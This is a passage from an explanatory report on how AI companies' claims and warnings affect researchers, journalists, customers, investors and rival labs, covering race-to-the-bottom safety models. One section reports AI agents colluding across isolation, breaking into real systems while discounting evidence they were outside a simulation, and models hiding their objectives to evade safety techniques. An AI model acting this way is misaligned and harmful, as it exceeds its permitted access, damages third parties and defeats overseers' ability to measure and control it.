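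But early beliefs can't show why a company describes a launch the way it does, or why investors backed its founders. If investors like to hear that AI will transform the world, they will give more money to founders who believe it will, including those who fear that change. The industry could then fill up with people whose warnings are sincere and also good for business.

Alexander also argues that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The government's order in June supports him. Anthropic lost sales of its best model for two weeks, shortly after filing to go public with a recent valuation of $965 billion, and Fortune wrote that the order could make investors less keen. Warnings can frighten customers and lead to stricter laws. The damage in June counts against the idea that warnings are an easy way to make money, but it doesn't show what Anthropic expected in April, because companies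 often run advertising campaigns that backfire. The order hit Anthropic and left OpenAI's models on sale, which fits poorly with the charge that companies want regulation to crush competitors.

### When the motive matters

A salesman can tell the truth, and a sincere person can be wrong. A company's motive matters mainly when nobody else can check its warning. Suppose one new model in five is really dangerous, and a company warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. If it also warns about 5 per cent of the harmless ones by mistake, 82 per cent of its warnings will be correct:

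0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82

If the company issues warnings for 45 per cent of harmless models because warnings help sales, only 33 per cent of its warnings will be correct. People who know of this commercial motive should trust an unsupported warning less. Once outsiders have tested the model, people can rely on the test results instead, and the motive hardly matters.

Events since April have supported the warnings about hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence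 that they were not.

The companies whose systems the models broke into suffered the same intrusion whether or not the models had intentions. This answers part of Seymour's case. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that fears of a hostile AI mistake a pattern in the model's behaviour for a real intention. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, cited the recent reports as grounds for aggressive regulation. His article appeared in The Nation, a left-wing magazine like Jacobin, two days before Seymour's.

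The break-ins are strong evidence only that models can attack real systems without anyone asking them to. They don't show why Anthropic issued its April warning, and they are far less serious than human extinction.

### The warnings in Anthropic's stock market filing

Anthropic published its prospectus for investors in October 2026. About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages concern risks to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern.

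US securities law gave Anthropic a reason to warn investors about the dangers of AI. Investors can sue a company whose registration statement misstates or omits something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If the company had not disclosed this risk and a disaster had followed, the omission would have been hard to defend in court.

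Risk warnings in a prospectus are unlikely to be advertising, but they are also imperfect evidence of what executives believe. Lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, because an extra warning does little harm and a missing one can lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's earlier public warnings, whatever the reason for them, also made it harder for the company to leave out the dangers of its models.

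Some of the warnings are much less flattering than the claim that a model can break into every major browser. Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

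## How researchers, journalists, customers and investors respond

Some people can check companies' claims more easily than others. A computer scientist can try a model on her own data, while a reporter on deadline usually can't. An investor may care less about whether a claim is true than about whether other investors will believe it.

### Researchers who distrust the rankings

For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers, all graduate students or postdocs. Seven knew that companies can tune models to do well on fixed benchmarks, and one brought up Meta's experimental Llama 4 model.

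The paradox in the title is that the researchers said they distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough starting guess, to narrow the choice before trying the models themselves. Sadeghi and colleagues say that all eight fitted this pattern, but their own counts suggest otherwise. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using one to filter models.

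Colleagues had more influence, with seven participants relying mainly on their recommendations. One said that 90 per cent of the models they used came from such recommendations. Participants trusted companies' own claims least, and several waited for other people to try a new model first. Publicity could still influence them indirectly, since a colleague may have learned about a model from a leaderboard or a launch post.

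Rankings had a clearer effect on publishing. All three participants who worked on language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best current models. Researchers in that field may therefore have to test a top-ranked model to get a paper accepted, even if they think the ranking is unreliable. Participants who worked on privacy, computer systems or how people use computers did not feel this pressure.

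Eight interviews can show that these attitudes exist and how people explain them, but not how common they are. Even with a random sample of eight, the share of all researchers who know about benchmark gaming could be anywhere from 47 per cent to nearly 100, but this sample wasn't random, because Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts. People may also fail to notice what influences their choices.

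### What journalists repeat

Nielsen concluded in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024) that AI coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes claims at face value. He was summarising existing research, most of it from before ChatGPT and some of it by the institute he directed. One of the main studies, described in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, covered eight months of reporting by six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. According to Nielsen, a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The figures show that companies strongly influenced what reporters covered, but an article about a product can still criticise it.

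In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article emphasised benefits or costs more, and whether the people it quoted had a stake in the AI product being discussed.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
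|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but the choice of sources may not have caused them. A reporter covering a useful new product will naturally call its maker, while one investigating a harmful system will look for critics. Quoting an outsider in the product article might not have changed its tone much.

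Vicsek and colleagues found little extravagant language in the articles they studied, and it was often confined to a sentence or two connected with people from the industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises appeared in more articles.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first ten months. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found both fascination with the technology and considerable unease. All three papers tended to treat AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain. Magalhães said journalists had served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. If so, even critical coverage can help the companies, because a manager who doubts a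 test score may still conclude the firm has to buy AI from somebody.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news stories about AI emphasized caution more than stories from elsewhere. But North American coverage is also more negative about other subjects, and the difference in caution shrank substantially once the researchers took tone into account. The caution may therefore reflect the habits of North American journalism more than doubts about AI companies' claims.

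In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who studies local news at the University of North Carolina, says that reporters rarely go back to ask whether a product worked. This is her impression rather than a measurement, but it fits how many outlets repeated OpenAI's misleading ARC-AGI-3 comparison when GPT-6 Astra launched.

These studies examined articles but did not measure their effect on readers. Baack and colleagues think the benchmarks companies highlight are likely to shape public perception, but they did not measure this either. An experiment could test this by showing some people a launch table as published and others a version in which every model was tested with the same settings, then asking both groups which model they would buy.

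### What customers' spending shows

The best evidence on customers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records of paid requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average account had used more than five models, and 70 per cent of accounts had used models from at least two companies. These customers can switch easily, so a persuasive launch could win business quickly.

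Customers move to new models, but mostly from the same companies. Near the end of the period, only 35 per cent of the ten models customers spent the most on were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 80 per cent of the ten companies they spent the most with. Many customers who try a company's models also leave soon. At the five largest developers in the study, between 41 and 58 per cent of new accounts came back at some point within 12 weeks, but only 6 to 13 per cent were still active in the twelfth week. Publicity may lead people to try a model, but it evidently doesn't keep most of them.

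Spending has also become more concentrated, even though the leading models' scores have drawn closer together. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Five equal companies would give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and three would give about 3,333. The figure rose from 1,996 to 3,436 on OpenRouter. If customers divided their spending according to test scores, narrower gaps should have spread the money more evenly. Customers may care more about reliability or a company's reputation than about scores, or a small lead in coding may be worth a lot to programmers. The marketplace also grew enormously in those two years, so most of the customers at the end were not there at the start.

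According to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Mert Demirer and colleagues found that the market shares of open and closed models on one marketplace changed with their relative price and capability. So customers seem to respond to capability. But a programmer who switches after trying a better model looks the same in such data as one who switches because of a chart. One way to tell them apart is to check whether use of the released Llama 4 Maverick dropped when its real, lower Arena rank came out, as it should have if rankings drive purchases.

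None of this is good evidence about large companies, which often buy models through long contracts or cloud providers. OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's use of language models, and developers are probably overrepresented among its customers. Sadeghi and colleagues write that companies often rely on ranking sites when they choose a model, but they interviewed only academics.

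### Share prices around launches

To find out how investors react to news, economists use a method called an event study. They compare a share's actual return (its percentage gain or loss) with the return they would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = *R* − (α + β*R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the return of the whole market. Economists estimate α and β from earlier trading. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market doesn't move. Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market rises 1 per cent and the share rises 4 per cent, the expected return is 1.5 per cent and the abnormal return is 2.5 per cent. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) uses a simpler version that subtracts the market's return from the share's, which would give an abnormal return of 3 per cent.

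Borri and colleagues applied the method to 29 launches by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They compared companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly with companies whose shares tend to fall, and did not study the developers' own shares. Retail was the most exposed industry. Over six trading days from each launch, the first group gained 1.7 percentage points more than the second. After adjustment for other common influences on returns, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, and this result fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

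For 36 launches by other developers, the adjusted gap was 0.3 points. The margins of error are wide enough that the difference between 0.9 and 0.3 could be due to chance, though it might also mean that investors pay more attention to the leading companies. The more exposed companies also did better in weeks without a major launch, by about 0.34 points a week, so launches can't account for all of the original 1.7 points.

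Björkegren came closer to testing whether investors respond to rank, using US government bonds. Investors usually demand a higher yield, or annual return, on bonds when they expect faster economic growth. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the 24 launches of closed models, and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the 23 launches of open-weight models. But the response did not differ consistently between models with high and low Arena ratings, or between models near the top of the leaderboard and those further behind.

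This is evidence against a strong effect of rank on investors' expectations, though 47 launches are too few to rule out a modest one. Bond yields also depend on the whole economy, so a new leader on Arena could matter a great deal to Google's shareholders without changing yields. Björkegren also looked at the shares of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

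The shares of OpenAI and Anthropic would provide a better test, but OpenAI isn't listed yet, and Anthropic went public ten days after it launched Claude Fable 5.2 and hasn't had a major launch since. Private investors don't seem to accept every company's claim to be ahead. OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model in September, but still had to lower its fundraising target and valuation that autumn.

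### Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek's release

On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17 per cent. Björkegren cites a news report that put the loss at a record $589 billion. Commentators blamed R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose low reported training costs made investors wonder whether AI companies would need so many chips. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 1.5 per cent that day, and subtracting that from Nvidia's fall gives an abnormal return of −15.5 per cent. If Nvidia's shares usually moved twice as much as the market, the abnormal return would be −14 per cent.

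The fall was too large to be ordinary noise, but the calculation can't show what caused it. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and in December it had published the low cost of training its previous model, V3. Its app had also topped Apple's American download chart by the day of the fall. Investors may have reacted to the model's test scores, its cost, the app's popularity or one another's selling.

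The result also depends on which days are counted. Borri and colleagues start from the release on 20 January, so their two-day window misses the fall, while their six-day window includes it and the next day's rebound of about 9 per cent. People remember this launch because the market's reaction was so extreme, which makes it weak evidence of what usually happens when a company releases a model.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7 per cent in one day in February 2023, after Reuters reported that an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a space telescope. The error is a plausible cause, but Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and Google gave a presentation on the day of the fall that disappointed many viewers. It is impossible to tell from one day's share price how much each event contributed.

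### Bets on who will be first

People can also bet directly on AI companies' progress. Björkegren notes that on the betting site Polymarket, the odds for GPT-5's release week began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. Investors who learn of a launch early may trade before it happens, which is a problem for event studies, so Björkegren starts measuring 15 trading days before a launch.

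Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have also offered bets on which company will lead Arena's text ranking at the end of a month. A contract pays $1 if the chosen company is first, so a price of 60 cents means traders put its chances at roughly 60 per cent. If the price jumps after an announcement, traders have changed their minds about the ranking, but not necessarily about which model is best, because a trader might also bet on a company for being good at gaming Arena.

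People who bet on Arena's ranking of AI models have a financial reason to interfere with it. Sadeghi and colleagues cite research showing that organised voting can change the order of models on sites like Arena. Employees of AI companies may also have an unfair advantage when betting, because Arena shares the scores from private tests only with the model's developer.

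## How one company's claims can speed up or slow down its rivals

Companies also read one another's announcements. A claim of progress might make a rival hurry, give up or carry on as planned, and economists have built several models to work out which. None of these models is based on records of what AI companies decided, so evidence for them has to come from experiments and episodes in the industry.

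### Trading safety for speed

The basic model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

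A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all *n* teams take the same precautions, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

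*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with a larger μ, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners.

### Why knowing more can add to the danger

When each team knows its own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions to make up for their weakness, so if all the teams are weak, a reckless one wins.

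If every team knows everyone's capability, the danger grows as the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ, shrinks. The runner-up can match the leader by setting its safety level at *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will therefore compete whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the leader has to cut its own safety to Δ/*e* to stay ahead. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

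The table applies the model's formulas to teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The other comparisons have exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger because it makes a weak team less likely to win.

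If published test scores are accurate, they move companies towards the bottom row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is accurate. If a runner-up exaggerated its progress, a leader that believed the claim would think its lead was smaller and cut its own precautions further, so the exaggeration could do harm even if it won no customers.

The model also makes three strong assumptions: one winner takes everything, precautions always slow a team down, and each team chooses only once. In practice, AI companies release new systems every few months, customers can use several at a time, and some will pay more for a safer one. The model shows how pressure to cut safety could arise, but its percentages don't measure the risk from real companies.

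Publishing a test score is also different from publishing the research behind it. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), companies stop racing if they publish all their research findings immediately. They then all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead, and each slows to the pace that would suit them all. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1 per cent.

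The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the size of the effect is illustrative. Gan also accepts that real companies publish late and keep some research private. A typical launch announcement is nearly the opposite of full publication, since rivals learn from it that they are behind but get little of what would help them catch up.

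### Restraint that rivals can see

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't respond to one another over time. If companies can do so, information about rivals may make them safer. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

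In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model of two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each company would rather stop, provided the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If each finds out only slowly, a company that stops falls behind while its rival continues, and both may keep racing until the disaster happens.

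Better visibility can also make companies less likely to stop early. If each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, faster news means it loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so both may wait. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in visibility can prevent an early stop, while a larger improvement would restore it.

Launch announcements provide little of this visibility because they cover only the models that companies choose to release. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) examines what happens when companies keep new models hidden for a fixed period before release. In this setup, each company can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the best released model gets ahead of safety research.

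Suppose safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and both companies have been keeping pace with it. If one secretly goes to full speed and its models stay hidden for six months, it will be ahead by three months of full-speed work before its rival sees anything. The rival can then go to full speed too, but it will still be behind by the same amount.

If the danger is low, neither company will hold back, however much it can see of the other's work. If the danger is high enough, each will hold back even without seeing the other's work. In between, restraint lasts only if the period when they can't see each other's work is short. A company could therefore benefit from proving to its rivals what it has and hasn't built, which is very different from announcing a record score.

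### News that discourages and news that spurs

A company may give up on a project because a rival has made progress. Suppose it needs to spend another $30 million to finish, would earn $100 million only if it finished first, and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Its expected profit is $20 million, so it carries on. Then a competitor announces a breakthrough, which cuts the company's chance to 20 per cent. Carrying on now means an expected loss of $10 million, so it quits.

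But suppose the company could also hurry by spending an extra 15. Before the news, hurrying would have raised its chance only from 50 to 60 per cent, which wasn't worth the money. After the news, hurrying raises its chance from 20 to 55 per cent and gives an expected gain of 10. The same announcement now makes the company speed up, so its response depends on whether it can still catch up at a reasonable cost.

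Research on patent races has mostly examined announcements that discourage rivals. Kocourek finds in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* that a company gains by revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already revealed one. Ding reports that a 2026 paper by Kocourek and Eugen Kováč works out when such news makes a rival stop its research. Ding also describes a model by Shao and colleagues in which announcing a milestone encourages rivals by showing that the goal is achievable, but also discourages them by showing that the announcer is further ahead. Companies in the model announce when the discouraging effect is stronger.

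In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, Zhang (2024) likewise expects news of a drug company's interim success to deter some competitors and encourage others, depending on how strong the company is.

AI research is expensive, so a leading company might hope to scare off smaller ones with an impressive launch, but it can hardly expect to scare off Google or OpenAI. When the leading companies are closely matched and well funded, an announcement is more likely to spur rivals on than to discourage them.

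### A warning that also reveals progress

Ding's own model explains why a company might warn the public about its AI even though the warning spurs a rival. Laboratory A tests its AI system and finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. It can stay silent or publish a warning, which helps others defend themselves. The warning contains no test scores, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so laboratory B takes it as a hint that A has made progress. B then decides whether to speed up its next project.

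| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that A is advanced, given a dangerous finding | 0.6 |
| *u* | How strongly B must believe that A is advanced for speeding up to be worthwhile | 0.5 |
| *K*_H | What A loses if B speeds up and A is advanced | 2 |
| *K*_L | What A loses if B speeds up and A is not advanced | 1 |
| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning, with every cost from 0 to *C* equally likely | 6 |
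| *b* | A's whole return from warning: protection from an accident plus any reward | 2 or 3 |

An advanced laboratory has more to lose from a rival's reaction, so *K*_H is larger than *K*_L. If *x* is the probability that B speeds up after a warning, an advanced laboratory with a dangerous finding will warn with probability (*b* − *K*_H*x*)/*C*, and a less advanced one with probability (*b* − *K*_L*x*)/*C*.

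With a return of 2, both kinds of laboratory would warn a third of the time if B never reacted. A warning would then leave B's belief at 0.6, high enough to make speeding up worthwhile, so B would react. If B instead always reacted, advanced laboratories would never warn, because (2 − 2)/6 = 0. Every warning would then come from a laboratory that wasn't worth chasing, so B would stop reacting.

In equilibrium, B reacts half the time, advanced laboratories warn one time in six, and the others warn one time in four. Since 0.6 × 1/6 equals 0.4 × 1/4, half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories. When B sees a warning, it therefore believes there is a 0.5 probability that it came from an advanced laboratory, and B does equally well whether it speeds up or not.

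When *q* is greater than *u*, the general formula is

*x* = *b*/*b*†, where *b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*)

The threshold here is *b*† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. B always speeds up if the return from warning is at least 4, and never speeds up if *q* is no greater than *u*.

If a government or the public rewards warnings, raising the return from 2 to 3, B speeds up after 75 per cent of warnings instead of 50. The share of dangerous findings that lead to a warning rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and the share that lead B to speed up rises from 10 to 22.5 per cent. B's belief about A stays at 0.5 because the reward tempts more advanced laboratories to warn, but B's more frequent reactions deter just enough of them. Someone who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or how advanced the companies issuing them were, would therefore not see that B was speeding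 up more often.

### Do such warnings make accidents less likely?

Ding assumes that an accident would harm both laboratories, A and B. If A's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident, then its voluntary warnings must reduce the risk, even though they sometimes make B hurry. A pays to prepare a warning and may lose business when B speeds up, so it would warn only if the warning prevented more danger than it caused.

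The guarantee no longer holds when A has another reason to warn. Suppose a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 2.5 percentage points, but B adds 4 points if it speeds up in response. With a return of 2, B speeds up half the time, which adds 2 points on average, so the warning lowers the overall risk by 0.5 points. With a return of 3, B's response adds 3 points on average, so the warning raises the overall risk by 0.5 points. The two effects cancel out at a return of 2.5.

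Publicity is one of these outside rewards. If a warning also attracts customers and investors, as critics said of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a company's decision to warn is no longer proof that the warning made the world safer. The company's motive therefore matters even when its warning is completely true. Some reward can still be useful, because a company that would suffer little from an accident may warn too rarely. In that case, a small subsidy reduces the risk.

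A confidential channel to defenders reduces the danger with fewer drawbacks. Suppose A can report privately for a return of 1.75 instead of 2, because a private report reaches fewer defenders. B would then speed up after only 12.5 per cent of public warnings, down from 50. If B reacted more often, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and speeding up after the remaining public warnings wouldn't be worthwhile for B. Advanced laboratories would also report 29 per cent of their dangerous findings, up from 17.

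The model leaves out much of what happens at a real launch. Anthropic published test scores alongside its warning about Mythos Preview, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the danger it described. The model also assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were secure, news of it would discourage B. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule, and suggests comparing what a rival did with what it had already planned, but such plans are rarely public.

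### Volunteers in a simulated race

An experiment can record the kinds of choices that companies keep private. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a technology company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

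Players also earned units of money in each round:

| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who went further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

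In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would get 68 each before any setback, but the maximum risk of 90 per cent would reduce that to about 7 on average. If one player always chose Safe, the other could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once. Even with a 10 per cent risk of losing it, that player would get about 99 units on average. Each player therefore had a strong temptation to edge ahead of a careful rival.

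From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference (an effect of −0.03 standard deviations). Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, took more risks than the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. People's risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

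The strongest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the simpler statistical model, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that people take risks because they are behind, is much weaker than the evidence that they match a rival's risks. In one of the two fullest statistical models, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result was barely statistically significant, and in the other model it was not significant. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking.

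Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they present the results as associations, not proof of cause. Every player had a rival, and there was no comparison group playing alone for the same prize, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful. Players also saw exactly what their rivals had done, whereas AI companies mostly have to rely on what their rivals say.

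In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The models shared no strategy, and some could recite the rules but could not keep track of the race, so they are a poor substitute for the executives who make these decisions.

### "Code red" at Google and OpenAI

In December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google moved several teams onto AI products and announced its chatbot Bard in early February 2023. According to a presentation the newspaper also reported on, Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that he had not issued a code red himself, but that others at the company may have used the phrase.

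On 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google launched Gemini 3, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to several news reports. He wanted them to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other work, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

The memo shows that OpenAI changed its priorities, but not that it launched GPT-5.2 early. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but that the model had been in development for many months. No company could build such a model in ten days. Moving people from advertising to ChatGPT also slows the advertising work, so a code red doesn't necessarily make a company faster overall.

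Neither episode isolates the effect of a public claim. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, without a table of test scores, and Google reacted to a product that huge numbers of people had begun to use. Google did publish scores for Gemini 3 that beat OpenAI's on many tests, but Google's AI app was also gaining users quickly. Altman told CNBC that month that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's business figures less than the company had feared. OpenAI may therefore have reacted partly to an impression of Google's success that its own figures didn't support.

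Famous episodes such as code reds also give the false impression that news of progress always makes rivals hurry, because a company that gives up doesn't declare an emergency. In 2024 Character.AI, which makes AI companions, stopped building its own large language models because training them had become too expensive. Its rivals' progress helped to raise the cost of competing, but no single announcement made it stop.

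### OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes problem

In another case, cited by Ding, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier-Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether smooth solutions always exist in three dimensions or can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

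This is better evidence than either code red that news of progress alone can spur a rival to act, because OpenAI had no competing product to try and no customers to win back. Competing to solve a famous mathematics problem also resembles the patent races in the models, because most of the credit goes to whoever solves it first, and a rumour that someone is close suggests that a solution is within reach.

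The account comes from OpenAI, which has some reason to present itself as quick to respond. The case is evidence of faster work but not of greater danger, because starting a research project on a theorem doesn't require anyone to shorten a safety test.

OpenAI was reacting to what it had heard about unreleased work elsewhere, as it was when it rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022, so a more modest launch announcement from a rival would not have prevented either reaction.

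## What rivalry has done to release speed and safety work

If competition has changed how companies behave, the effects should appear in how often they release models, how long they test them and what they promise about safety. The most direct evidence is a company's own statement that competition was a reason for a change. Accounts from unnamed staff are weaker evidence, and a change that merely happened while rivalry was growing is the weakest.

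### More releases, closer together

The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied made 139 releases in 2025, about one a month each, but a single year can't show a trend. Anthropic's launch dates go back further, so the table counts each launch that gave the company a new best model on at least one broad measure, starting with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

| Period | New best models | Average gap |
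|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to February 2025 | 3 | 17 weeks |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| February to November 2026 | 6 | 7 weeks |

The gap fell by more than half, but the last row depends on which models are included. Without Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which belong to a separate line from the Fable models, the gap in 2026 would be ten weeks, the same as the year before.

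The gaps between OpenAI's whole-number GPT releases show no steady trend. About 15 months passed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, 33 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, 29 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 13 between GPT-5 and GPT-6. The second-shortest gap came before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had hardly any commercial competition. But OpenAI chooses which models get a new whole number, and it released many others in between.

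Faster research could shorten the gaps without any rivalry:

time between releases = improvement per release / improvement per month

A company can launch models more often because its research has sped up or because it settles for smaller improvements. A company that gains one point a month on some test and launches after every four points will launch every four months. It would launch every two months if its research became twice as fast, or if it launched after every two points instead. Smaller improvements would point more clearly to rivalry, because a company under no pressure has less reason to launch a minor upgrade. Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index too often for the index to show whether the improvements between launches are smaller now than in 2024.

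Research has probably become faster, because companies like Anthropic now have their models do a growing share of it. A company with no competitors would use models this way too, but competition also helped raise the money that paid for the research. Release dates are therefore weak evidence of rivalry's effect on release speed.

### Shorter tests and late system cards

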